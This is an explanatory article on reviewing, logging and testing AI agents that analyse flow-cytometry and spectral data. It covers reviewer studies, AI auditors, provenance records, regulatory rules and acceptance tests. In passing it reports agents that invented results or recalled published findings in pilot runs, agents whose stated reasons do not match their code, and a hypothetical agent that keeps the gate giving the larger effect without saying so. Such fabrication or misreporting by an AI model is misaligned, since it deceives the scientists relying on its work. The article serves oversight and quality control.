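The agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, first ran the script unchanged and inspected the result beside the spectrum. It could then accept the value, attempt a repair or return "not a number". A repair could lower the R² threshold, but not below 0.989. It could also move the upper end of the fitted stretch, to no more than 0.08 electronvolts below the edge, or slightly change the stretch's width. The agent had three attempts per spectrum, had to explain each change, and started every spectrum in a fresh session. It couldn't alter the measurements, search the web or see the values from the original campaign.

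The script produced values for 183 films, and the agent kept all 183 values. The agent repaired 16 of the 20 failures, nine of those 16 only by lowering the R² threshold, and returned no value for the other four. One of those four spectra had broad shoulders and several changes of slope but no clear edge. A longer search would probably have found a straight stretch to fit, but its slope would not have been an Urbach energy.

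The study shows that an agent can run such a protocol on a whole dataset and record a reason for each exception. It doesn't show that the repaired values are right, because the paper doesn't compare them with an expert's analysis or a repeat measurement. Wakabayashi and Ogawa also acknowledge that the script had visibly failed on every film that needed intervention, so they can't tell whether the agent would recognise a completed but wrong result. The agent accepted all 183 values, which is correct if they were all sound, but an agent that accepted every finished result would have had the same score.

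At least one repair is worth rechecking. The agent accepted an Urbach energy of 1,573 meV for one film, while the other 15 repaired values were between 146 and 585 meV. The fit used nine points, and the agent recorded that wider stretches of the spectrum were curved. The limits that people set also affected which repairs were accepted. At least five accepted repairs had an R² between 0.989 and 0.990, so a minimum of 0.990 would have excluded them.

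Li and colleagues sort agents into four levels of autonomy, from fixed workflows to systems that set their own research agenda. Finch and the spectral agent would probably both be at the second level, for agents that adapt their calculations, but Finch had far more freedom. A laboratory therefore needs to specify exactly what its agent may change.

For cytometry, the agent might be allowed three attempts to shift a gate by a set amount across a whole plate, and be required to return no value for any well with fewer than a minimum number of live cells. The report should list every well without a value. Most of these wells will have been treated with toxic drugs, and silently dropping them would make the remaining results look better than they are.

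### What scientists want to keep under their own control

Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences about AI agents in research. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

Many of the scientists welcomed help with large datasets, code and paperwork, but wanted to check more than the final answer. Researchers may need to know whether an agent followed the requested method, which sources it left out and what information it accessed. Several of the scientists already compared AI answers with the original publications because they worried about confident responses with subtle mistakes. A technically correct result may therefore be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it, or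 if the agent opened files that the researcher hadn't authorised.

Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how those tasks are carried out and evaluated. Some researchers were concerned about skill. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning techniques they hoped to teach later, and another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from it. A cytometry laboratory whose staff no longer draw gates will eventually have nobody able to review gates.

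Seventeen people from an existing network of survey participants can't represent scientists in general, and Ai2 itself builds AI tools for science. The interviews also record what people want to check, which may differ from the errors they would catch.

### How reviewers miss errors

In experiments, people checking AI-written code have often left defects in it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the supplied checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but fixed just 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

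Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, but it was often too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing one charge with an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

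In cytometry, reviewers can check a well whose answer they already know. For example, they can confirm that the wells without beads stay dark, which is a more specific check than asking the agent whether its gates are right, and one that can fail.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. The defects were small faults planted in unfamiliar code, and the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor estimate of the share of bad gates a cytometrist would catch.

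Reviewers can miss serious flaws even when they are warned about mistakes and offered money to find them. Virk and Liu told their first ten participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the best three reviewers. No flaw was obvious to all ten, and there were serious flaws that none of them noticed. Dividing the explanation into separate steps helped with a simple flaw, in which the AI had to find the best price in a range but tested only one price. Eight of nine people noticed it with the divided explanation, compared with five of ten with the original. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. A short list of steps may therefore be more useful to reviewers than one that includes alternatives.

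Setting a gate is partly a matter of judgement, and reviewers may follow the agent's judgement without realising it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert working with an agent still makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farms. Each analyst faced four methodological choices, each with two defensible options, such as measuring yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner lists several in *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). A coin flip decided which option the agent would make an honest case for.

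The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that timing.

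Following the agent was not a mistake in this trial, because both options were sound. But when two sound gates give different fold changes, reviewers who follow the agent would be letting it choose the effect size, while their signatures would make the decision look independent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly argues that if a reviewer anchors on the agent's framing, the review measures agreement with the agent rather than the claim's validity.

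Expertise may not protect against this. An article in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers with computer assistance. As a simple precaution, reviewers can draw their own debris gate on two control wells before they open the agent's version. They can then compare the agent's gate with their own instead of relying only on the agent's argument, and a large difference needs an explanation.

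### A second model as reviewer

AI reviewers are quick, don't get bored and catch real errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, audit agents found that the analysis had treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as paralogs, which are related genes that arose when an ancestral gene was copied. Many of these names, such as CD3 and CD4, only identify proteins on the cell surface. The mistake had compromised that round's conclusion. The paper still assigns experts to check biological assumptions and question the most important analyses.

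In the largest test, by Bertran and colleagues, an AI auditor read full transcripts and rejected about a third of the runs. The team added the auditor after some agents in pilot runs invented results and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. A reviewer who saw only the finished reports could have missed both problems.

Under the neutral prompt, the auditor rejected 5% of the runs by its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19% to 29% of the other models' runs. Sonnet's analyses could have been better, or the auditor could have favoured its own model. Bertran and colleagues think it is impractical for people to review every defensible analysis, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to evaluate AI auditors. The auditor's miss rate is therefore unknown. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) also warns that automated reviewers may repeat the errors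 of the systems they review.

A second model is probably most useful for checks that have a definite answer. It can write its own code to recount the events after each gate from the FCS files and the approved boundaries, and report any well where its count differs. It should do this before reading the first agent's explanation. It can also compare the degrees of freedom with the number of wells. But if somebody typed the wrong drug into the well map, both models will read the same wrong name, and only a person with the bench notes can correct it.

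### Full review, sampling or flagged cases

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that agents can work for days or weeks, producing more than a scientist may be able to review. It adds that an agent's answers to questions about its work may not reflect how it reached the result, so asking the agent is no substitute for reviewing the work.

A laboratory can review every analysis, only those flagged by automatic rules, or a sample weighted towards the riskiest. Suppose 20 of its 200 analyses contain a silent error, and a careful review takes half an hour per analysis and finds 80% of errors. Automatic rules, such as flagging an analysis when gating keeps less than half the share of cells in a well that it keeps in the controls, flag 30 analyses, including 12 of the faulty ones. The risk-weighted sample includes all 40 analyses that will decide the next experiment,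 which contain ten of the errors, and one in ten of the other 160.

| Approach | Analyses reviewed | Hours | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 200 | 100 | 16 |
| Flagged cases only | 30 | 15 | 9.6 |
| Risk-based sampling | 56 | 28 | 8.8 |
| Flagged cases plus one in ten of the rest | 47 | 23.5 | 10.2 |

Full review finds the most errors if the reviewers stay alert. If they tire and catch only 40%, they find eight errors, fewer than careful review of the flagged cases would find, and do nearly seven times the work. Some evidence suggests that attention fades quickly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 planted defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, although those 11 tasks came from only six people. Someone reviewing 200 mostly correct analyses would go through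 long stretches with no errors to find.

Reviewing flagged cases takes little time, but it finds only the kinds of error that someone has written a rule for. The spectral agent worked this way, intervening only where the script had failed. Risk-based sampling finds slightly fewer errors in this example, but eight of the 8.8 it finds are in analyses that the laboratory is about to act on.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged cases finds few additional errors, but it lets reviewers estimate how many the rules miss. A useful estimate needs a fairly large sample. If an expert checked 30 of the 183 values that the spectral agent accepted and found nothing wrong, up to about 15 of the 183 could still be faulty.

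In a plate-based experiment, many decisions apply to every well, so one person can fully review the channel, the well map, the gates, the plate correction and the statistical test once per plate. Automatic flags can then pick out individual wells for review, and the reviewer can check a few randomly chosen wells to test the flags. Any result that will lead to months of further work should get a full review, whatever the flags show.

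Two careful reviewers should agree on the well map, the event counts and the degrees of freedom, but cytometrists disagree about where to draw gates, so a reviewer's approval doesn't make a gate correct. A reviewer should reject a gate only if it is indefensible, not merely because they would have drawn it elsewhere. If two reviewers still disagree, the agent can run the analysis with both gates and report both fold changes.

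## Records that allow an analysis to be rebuilt

Robin's figure for ripasudil fell from 7.5 to 1.89, and a reader with a full record of both analyses could probably have found out why within a day. The final script alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show the gates the agent tried first, the plots it used or the wells somebody removed by hand.

### What to keep

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
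| Raw FCS files and the well map, each with a hash | Did the analysis start from the files the cytometer saved and the map the technician typed? |
| The full prompt, including any standing instructions | What had people already decided, and did the wording ask for a particular result? |
| The model's exact version and settings | Which model made the decisions? |
| Every version of the code that the agent ran | Which calculation produced the number? |
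| The software environment | Which release of each package did the calculation? |
| Random seeds | Will a clustering step find the same clusters again? |
| Gate coordinates, with their scale and compensation matrix | Which events counted? |
| Excluded wells, with the reason and the time | Did anyone drop a well after seeing its result? |
| Every plot the agent used | What was the agent's evidence for placing the gate there? |
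| Human edits | Which decisions did a person make? |
| Analyses tried and dropped | How many results could the agent have reported? |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so two files with the same hash can be treated as identical. The laboratory should calculate the hashes as the files leave the cytometer, before the agent can open the folder. A file saved under the wrong well's name will still match its recorded hash, so a match doesn't show that the file is the right one. A mismatch can be harmless, because exporting a file again from cytometry software can change its header without changing any events.

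Companies update the model behind a product name, so the name alone doesn't identify the model. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, lists what a reader may need for each decision a model makes, including the model's version and settings, the exact input, any estimate of confidence, the rule that turned the output into an action, and the action itself. For a gate, the exact input includes the plot. A boundary that looks wrong on an arcsinh axis may have been reasonable on the linear plot the agent used, and a reviewer needs the saved image to see that.

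Analyses that the agent drops are the easiest to lose. When it edits a block in a notebook, the new code replaces the old, so the software around the agent has to save a copy of the code each time the block runs. Storage is not an obstacle, because a file with 10,000 events and 16 channels takes up about 640 kilobytes at four bytes per value, and a whole 96-well plate takes up about 61 megabytes.

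### Rerunning the code and rerunning the agent

Saved code should give the same number every time it runs on the same files with the same software and seeds, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If it gives a fold change of 1.45 the first time and 1.52 the second, something is missing from the record. In a notebook, that is often the order in which the blocks of code were run. They can run in any order, so a result may depend on a block that the agent later changed or deleted. For an agent like Finch, which worked in a notebook inside a container, the test is to run the notebook from top to bottom in a fresh copy of the container.

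Most published notebooks would not reproduce their original results if rerun. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Samuel and Mietchen (2024) of 10,388 biomedical notebooks whose listed software would install. Only 1,203 ran to the end without an error, and 879 of those (73%) gave the original result. The bigger obstacle was therefore getting the code to run, and the most common cause of failure was a software library that was missing or wouldn't load.

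When the agent is rerun, the model makes every decision again. A language model normally draws each word from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different code. Setting the model to always take the most probable word reduces the variation, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice between two almost equally probable words, and one different word early on may lead to a different gate. A seed in the analysis code fixes the starting points of a clustering algorithm but has no effect on the model. A second agent run is therefore a new analysis, useful for measuring how much results vary between runs. If it gives 1.6 instead of 1.45, that isn't evidence that the record of the first run is faulty.

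A successful rerun of the code shows that the record is complete, but the analysis may still be wrong. For example, the script that left out 184 eyes in the clinical study would leave out the same eyes each time it was run.

Saved code is also useful because nobody can rerun the agent once a company withdraws the model. The code still works if the laboratory kept the environment it ran in. A written description of the methods is a poor substitute for the code, as Alizadeh and colleagues found when their agents tried to reproduce published coefficients.

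### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

Agents usually give a reason for each step, and these reasons are worth keeping because they help a reviewer follow the analysis. But the model generates them as text, which is not guaranteed to match the calculation.

Suppose an agent writes that it removed doublets by comparing pulse area with pulse height, but its code keeps every event in which area divided by height is below 10. On this instrument the ratio is about 1 for single cells and close to 2 for doublets, so the filter removes nothing. The code runs, the explanation describes a standard method, and the next plot is titled "Single cells". The mistake is visible in the event counts, because 9,200 events went into the gate and 9,200 came out.

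An agent's explanation can also leave out what influenced its choice. Brueckner and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. An agent that tried two gates and kept the one that gave the larger effect might say only that the chosen gate separated the cells more cleanly.

The facts in the log should therefore come from the code as it runs. The program that runs the agent can record the coordinates that reached the gating function and the number of events on either side of the boundary. The agent's explanation belongs in a separate field, labelled as the agent's.

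### A log entry for a changed gate

In the earlier example, coded well 47 lost over half its events at the debris gate. Suppose the plots for that well and two others with the same treatment show a dense cluster of healthy cells just outside the boundary. The agent proposes a new boundary for the whole plate.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 31, 12 November 2026, 14:05 |
| Gate | Debris gate, all 96 wells of plate 2 |
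| Axes | FSC area and SSC area, linear scale, in thousands |
| Old corners | (60, 10), (250, 10), (250, 200), (60, 200) |
| New corners | (42, 15), (250, 15), (250, 200), (42, 200) |
| Proposed by | Agent, run 3, with the exact model version |
| Agent's stated reason | Dense cluster without dead-cell stain lies left of the boundary in wells 12, 47 and 83 |
| Evidence | Hashes of the script and of the four plots used |
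| Vehicle wells, average | 9,200 events before, 140 gained, 50 lost, 9,290 after |
| Wells 12, 47 and 83, average | 4,700 events before, 3,100 gained, 100 lost, 7,700 after |
| Approver | R. Osei, cytometrist, approved the gate at 14:32 |
| Fold change for the coded treatment | 1.45 with the old gate, 1.25 with the new one, calculated at 15:10 |

The entry lists gains and losses separately because the net change doesn't show how many events were replaced. The vehicle wells gained 90 events overall, but a gate that added 2,090 events and dropped 2,000 would show the same net change while counting a substantially different set of cells.

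The times matter too. The software calculated the fold change 38 minutes after the approval, so the approver couldn't have picked the gate for its effect on the result. If the calculation had come first, a reader would have reason to trust the approval less. The new gate cuts the apparent increase from 45% to 25% because the recovered cells were dimmer than those the old gate had kept. The final report should give both figures.

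### What MIFlowCyt and Gating-ML already cover

Cytometrists had standards for part of this record long before analysis agents existed. MIFlowCyt (Minimum Information about a Flow Cytometry Experiment) is a 2008 checklist from the International Society for Advancement of Cytometry. Researchers who follow it describe the purpose of the experiment, the samples and stains, the instrument and its settings, and the analysis, including compensation and gates. It doesn't specify a file format, so a paper can satisfy it with a paragraph and a few plots from which no computer could rerun the analysis.

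Gating-ML, from the same society, is a file format for gates. It can store rectangles, polygons, ellipses and quadrants, and rules for combining them, such as "inside gate A but not gate B". It also stores the compensation and scale that each gate depends on, which guards against applying an arcsinh cut-off to untransformed data. Another program that supports the format can apply the same gates to the same FCS files and should count the same events.

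The MIFlowCyt and Gating-ML standards both describe a finished analysis. MIFlowCyt has no item for a prompt, a model version or the analyses that an agent dropped. A Gating-ML file records the current gate boundary but not the previous one, the reason for the change or who approved it. A laboratory could put those details in the format's custom fields, but other programs would probably ignore them. It is simpler to save a new Gating-ML file at every change and put its hash in the log entry.

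If an algorithm sets the gates, the laboratory needs to keep both its instructions and the gates it produced. For OpenCyto, this means keeping the template, the software version and the gate coordinates for every well, because the template contains no coordinates and a later release of the software could place a gate somewhere else. Finak and colleagues also built OpenCyto to import gates drawn by hand in FlowJo, a commercial program, so one saved file can hold both an agent's gates and a cytometrist's.

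### Proposals for recording what agents do

A result's provenance is the history of how it was produced. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends W3C PROV, a general web standard for provenance. It adds the agent's prompts, responses and decisions to the record of files and calculations. When one agent's output becomes another's input, a reader can then trace an error to its source.

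*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes several other proposals. AgentTrails uses an agent's steps to work out which files depend on which. F(AI)2R records whether a person or an AI made each contribution and whether anyone has verified it. Another proposal keeps an event in the record even when readers cannot see its contents, which would suit patient data. AIPOCH Open-Science's own format, the .science package, saves a research session so that a colleague can open it, but they can repeat the calculations only if the package includes the input files and the software environment. Brueckner and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no common scheme for what an agent's record should contain.

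In K-Dense BYOK, the research assistant that Brueckner and colleagues developed, the application logs each of the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to the log. Each entry gives the action, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files read or written, with their hashes. When the agent runs a script, the application compares the folder before and after. It labels a link between a step and a file "observed" if the comparison is clear, "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have made the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's output. If the agent redraws a figure after writing about it, the application marks the text as citing an outdated version.

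The log doesn't capture random seeds or the versions of Python and its libraries, a large gap that its developers acknowledge. On its own, it therefore can't support an exact rerun. It also doesn't record what happens inside a script, so it might show that a script produced the results file but not which wells the script averaged. It stores at most 200 file links per step. If a script saves one plot per well for three full 96-well plates, the log drops 88 of the 288 links and records how many it dropped.

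The agent also runs with the researcher's permissions, and the log is a text file in the project folder, so a stray command could in principle change it. A hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, makes such a change visible unless something also recalculates all the later hashes. The laboratory can detect that too if it copies the latest hash to a place where the agent can't write.

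Brueckner and colleagues, who develop K-Dense BYOK, gave the same 20 research prompts to it, Claude Science and Biomni Lab. Every K-Dense BYOK folder contained agent-written files recording the software environment, while no folder from the other two products did. Most of the K-Dense BYOK folders also had a command to regenerate the results, compared with a few from Biomni Lab and none from Claude Science. The developers note that, according to Anthropic, Claude Science keeps the code and environment inside the application, so the record may exist without reaching a colleague who receives only the folder. A laboratory can test any product by exporting one analysis and trying to rerun it on another computer.

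### The rules for regulated laboratories

The main US rule on electronic records is *Part 11* of Title 21 of the federal regulations (eCFR, 1997). It applies to electronic records that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require, and to those submitted to the agency under the main food, drug and public health laws. Laboratories under the rule must validate their systems and keep secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

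Each electronic signature belongs to one person and stands in for their handwritten one. An agent therefore can't sign off its own gate, and a scientist who lets an agent sign with their password breaks the rule. Even if the agent signs nothing, a shared login means the audit trail will record the agent's changes as the scientist's. Giving the agent its own account avoids this.

In later guidance on the scope of Part 11, the FDA acknowledged concerns that some readings of the rule would raise costs and discourage new technology. It adopted a narrower reading and said it would not normally enforce certain requirements, including those for audit trails, under Part 11 alone. Other FDA rules may still require the same records.

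The European Union's equivalent is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. It covers every computerised system used in GMP work. It is less strict than Part 11 about having an audit trail, since manufacturers should only consider one on the basis of a risk assessment. But they should also document the reason for any change to or deletion of relevant data, which Part 11's clause on audit trails doesn't mention. Systems should record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data, and when.

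Annex 11 is under revision, and the 2011 text applies until the Commission brings a new version into force. The revision would tighten the controls on audit trails, signatures and security, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The draft requires independent staff to review the audit trail, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, so the scientist who ran an agent could not review its log. The consultation closed in October 2025. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an industry conference that by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but had not reviewed them in detail. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the Commission. Annex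 22, a companion document on validating AI models, was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

Whether these rules apply depends on the purpose of the work, not on the instrument. Annex 11 applies to a laboratory that uses flow cytometry to test batches of an antibody drug before their release in the EU, and Part 11 applies to a company that submits electronic records of an animal safety study to the FDA. Cell therapies have their own GMP guidelines in the EU, separate from Annex 11. Most academic research falls outside both Annex 11 and Part 11, including early drug screens in cell lines, such as Robin's. A university laboratory can still come under Part 11, for example if it runs an FDA-regulated clinical trial.

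Outside regulated laboratories, the standard depends mostly on the institution, the funder and the journal. Ai2 concluded from its interviews that researchers need clear institutional guidelines for checking and disclosing work done with AI. Meanwhile, a university laboratory can follow two practices from regulated laboratories with very little effort, by giving the agent its own account and recording the name of the person who approved each gate.

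## Testing an agent before its results are relied on

Reviews and records cover one analysis at a time. A laboratory that wants to use an agent on its next hundred plates also needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes on this kind of work. No published benchmark appears to score a whole analysis of raw FCS files, so the laboratory has to run the agent on files for which it already knows the correct results, and decide what counts as a pass before it sees the agent's output.

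### Files with known answers

A technician can make test samples by mixing cells that were given beads with cells that weren't, so that the bead-fed cells make up 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the total. Some bead-fed cells won't have taken up any beads, but the share of positive cells should still double from the 10% mix to the 20% mix, and double again at 40%. Mixing heat-killed and live cells in known proportions tests the viability gate in the same way. Small discrepancies may come from the pipetting.

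Laboratories can also buy reference cells. Finak and colleagues had their nine laboratories stain freeze-dried control cells first, to avoid variation from freezing and thawing. But freeze-drying changed how some markers stained, which made some cell types hard to assess. An agent's score on reference cells may therefore differ from its score on real samples.

Calibration beads test the steps before gating. Ross uses a mixture of eight kinds of bead, each with a known brightness, so an agent that reads the right channels should find eight clusters. Two of the clusters overlap completely in one colour channel and separate only when the software uses two. Beads don't die or change shape, so they are a poor test of gates meant for cells.

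To test an agent's gating, the laboratory needs real files that at least two experts have each gated separately. The difference between the experts shows how much agreement anyone can expect from the agent. The people who write the agent's prompt should not see these files, because a file stops being a fair test once somebody has studied the agent's failure on it and reworded the prompt. If a team tries ten prompts on the same 20 files, and each prompt would really succeed on 80% of files, the best of the ten will score about 93% on average, assuming their errors are independent.

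*Annex 22*, a draft rule on AI in medicines manufacturing from the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates, gives detailed instructions for keeping test files separate. Developers should never have had access to the files, and the laboratory should record when and how many times it used each one. If a small team can't keep development and testing apart, anyone who might have seen the test files should work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

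Nobody outside the company that develops a language model knows exactly what was in its training data. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that this conflicts with any rule requiring provably independent test data. A laboratory can reduce the problem by testing on its own unpublished files.

Expert-gated files don't have a known drug effect, but a laboratory can create one by taking the files from 12 vehicle wells, labelling six of them as drug wells, and raising the bead signal in those six by 50%. Suppose the vehicle wells read 1,000, of which 300 is background. The bead signal rises from 700 to 1,050, so the altered wells read 1,350. An agent that subtracts the background should report a fold change close to 1.5, and one that doesn't will report about 1.35. The draft Annex 22 advises against generated test data unless the laboratory can fully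 justify it. The justification here is that real drug experiments rarely have a known effect size.

### Planted faults and unusable files

An agent that does well on clean files may still miss a fault, so the laboratory should also test it on copies to which faults have been added deliberately. Each added fault should leave evidence the agent can find.

| Planted fault | Evidence in the files | Acceptable response |
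|---|---|---|
| A drug well swapped with a no-bead well | The "drug" well is dark and the "no-bead" well glows | Report both wells and stop |
| Missing compensation | Single-stained controls show light in the wrong channels | Calculate a matrix from the controls and report it, or stop |
| Compensation applied twice | Cells bright in one dye fall well below zero in another channel | Return to the original values and report the fault |
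| Two marker names exchanged | Each single-stained control glows under the other marker's name | Ask a person to check the stains |
| A failed stain | A sample known to carry the marker shows no positive cells | Return no value for that marker |
| Almost no live cells | The count after the viability gate | Return no value for that well |

A swap of two drug wells usually can't be detected from the measurements, so it would be unfair to fail an agent for missing it. If the cytometer writes each well's position into the file header, though, the agent can compare that position with the file name.

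The test set also needs undamaged files, because an agent that reports a fault in every file would catch all the planted faults but be useless in practice. The laboratory could, for example, mix 30 damaged files with 30 clean ones. It should count missed faults and false alarms separately. An agent that repairs a fault without reporting it should not get full marks, even if its final number is right, because the laboratory needs to know that its cytometer or well map has a problem.

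Files with no usable signal test whether the agent can decline to give a value. Difficult but usable files, such as those with a dim stain, test whether it declines too often. The laboratory then needs to know the share of usable files for which the agent gave a value, and the share of those values that were right.

### What FlowXAI's confidence ratings are worth

A system that rates its own certainty can send the doubtful cases to people. Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for FlowXAI, which diagnoses a group of blood and lymph cancers from cytometry files, in *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma*. FlowXAI learns several sets of rules, each based on the brightness of particular markers, and combines their results; it is not a language model. It rates a diagnosis as confident if the rules agree completely,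 probable if they agree strongly, and challenging otherwise.

The main test used 19,493 blood samples from a laboratory in Munich, which the researchers divided at random into training and test sets 100 times. FlowXAI was right in 94.3% of the cases it rated as confident, 86.9% of those it rated as probable and 79.5% of those it rated as challenging. The share of cases rated as confident ranged from 52% to 73% in most of the divisions, so the result from a single division could have been misleading.

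The researchers then used samples from a second centre, in Marburg, with different antibodies. The task was to tell lymphoma from healthy blood.

| Rating | Share of samples | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 samples tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 57% | 99% | 6 |
| Probable | 31% | 89% | 34 |
| Challenging | 12% | 69% | 37 |

A laboratory that accepted every answer would make about 77 errors per 1,000 samples. Accepting only the confident answers would reduce that to about six, but the laboratory would have to send 430 of the samples to its experts.

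These figures come from samples that FlowXAI's quality filter had classified as typical, although accuracy was similar for confident and probable cases among the atypical ones. The researchers also retrained the system on 200 Marburg samples in each trial, so the result shows that the method can work at a second centre, but not that a model trained elsewhere would work there without retraining. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that they ran the quality filter on all the Munich samples before splitting them. They did not test the system with deliberate compensation errors, drifting signals or new batches of reagent.

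The quality filter is useful on its own. It divides each plot of two markers into nine tiles, measures the share of events in each, and flags samples whose pattern is unusual. Experts examined 100 flagged samples and found that 96 had a technical or biological problem that would hamper diagnosis. Few of the flags were false alarms, but this result doesn't show how many bad samples the filter missed.

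An analysis agent that writes "high confidence" beside a fold change has no track record showing that its confidence ratings are reliable. The laboratory can build one by asking the agent to rate its confidence in each test result and checking whether the highly rated results are right more often than the others. If they aren't, the laboratory should ignore the ratings.

### The shuffled-label test

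A laboratory can check for false positives without knowing whether the drug has an effect. It takes data from a real plate and randomly reassigns the treatment labels among the drug and vehicle wells, so any link between label and signal is due to chance. It then runs the full analysis 200 times, reshuffling the labels each time, and records how often p is below 0.05.

A sound test should give about 10 significant results, which is 5% of 200. The count should fall between 4 and 16 about 97% of the time. Thirty would clearly indicate a fault, since a sound test would produce that many in fewer than one in a million attempts.

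Thirty is close to what one of the mistakes described earlier would produce. If an agent scales every well to the vehicle mean and ignores the error in that mean, about 33 of the 200 shuffles would come out significant on a plate with many wells in each group. Counting cells as replicates would make about 152 significant in the earlier example with 4,000 cells per well.

The details of the shuffle matter:

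- Labels should move only within a plate. Moving them between plates would mix differences between plates into the comparison.
- The no-bead and unstained wells should keep their labels, or the agent will find a glowing "no-bead" well and rightly stop.
- If the experiment treated whole animals, each animal's samples must keep a common label when the labels move.
- The plate needs enough wells. Three drug wells and three vehicle wells can be divided in only 20 ways, so 200 shuffles would repeat the same few comparisons.

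The laboratory must also repeat every step that could depend on the labels. If it shuffles them only for the final t-test, it will miss an agent that tries several gates and keeps the one with the smallest p-value. For a free agent, this means 200 complete runs. At the cost and speed that Miao and colleagues reported for their agents, these runs would cost about $340 and take about 50 hours of computing, though the laboratory can do many of them at once.

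A count far below 10 is also a warning, because a test that almost never finds an effect will miss real ones. The wells with an artificial 1.5-fold increase can show whether this has happened. Shuffling can't reveal a wrong channel or a misplaced gate that affects all wells equally. It also can't reveal a wrong well map, because it scrambles the map.

### Setting acceptance limits

Acceptance limits should cover the gates, the percentages and the final effect, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

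For gates, the usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expert's gate contains 8,000 events and the agent's contains 8,200, with 7,700 in both. Precision is 7,700/8,200, or 0.94, recall is 7,700/8,000, or 0.96, and F1 is 0.95. Whether that is good enough depends on how closely experts agree with each other. If two experts reach an F1 of only 0.93 when compared with each other, it would be unreasonable to require 0.98 from the agent.

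The laboratory should calculate F1 separately for treated and vehicle wells. An average of 0.90 could come from 0.90 in both, or from 0.98 in the vehicle wells and 0.82 in the treated ones, and the second pattern can make a drug appear to have an effect when it has none. Each cell type also needs its own limit. In the nine-laboratory study, automated gating agreed poorly with the central experts on two groups of CD8 T cells at several sites.

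For percentages, the laboratory subtracts the expert's value from the agent's in each file. The mean of these differences is the bias. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences if they are roughly normally distributed, are

bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If 40 files give a bias of 0.5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 2, the limits of agreement run from −3.4 to +4.4. A laboratory that had decided to tolerate 5 points would narrowly pass the agent. But with 40 files, each limit is uncertain by about 1.1 points, so the upper one could be as high as 5.5. Correlation is a poor substitute because an agent that always reads 10 points too high correlates perfectly with the expert. Differences in points also mean little for rare cells, since reporting 0.4% instead of 0.2% is an error of only 0.2 points but doubles the count.

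The limit on error in the fold change should follow from the decision the fold change will inform. Suppose the laboratory pursues any drug with a fold change of at least 1.5 and doesn't want to spend time on drugs whose true effect is 1.2 or less. An agent that overstates effects by 25% would turn 1.2 into 1.5, so overstatement must stay below 25%. On a ratio scale, the matching limit for understatement is 20%, because 1/1.25 is 0.8. Robin's original figure of 7.5 would have failed this test against the human's 1.75, and the published 1.89 would have passed.

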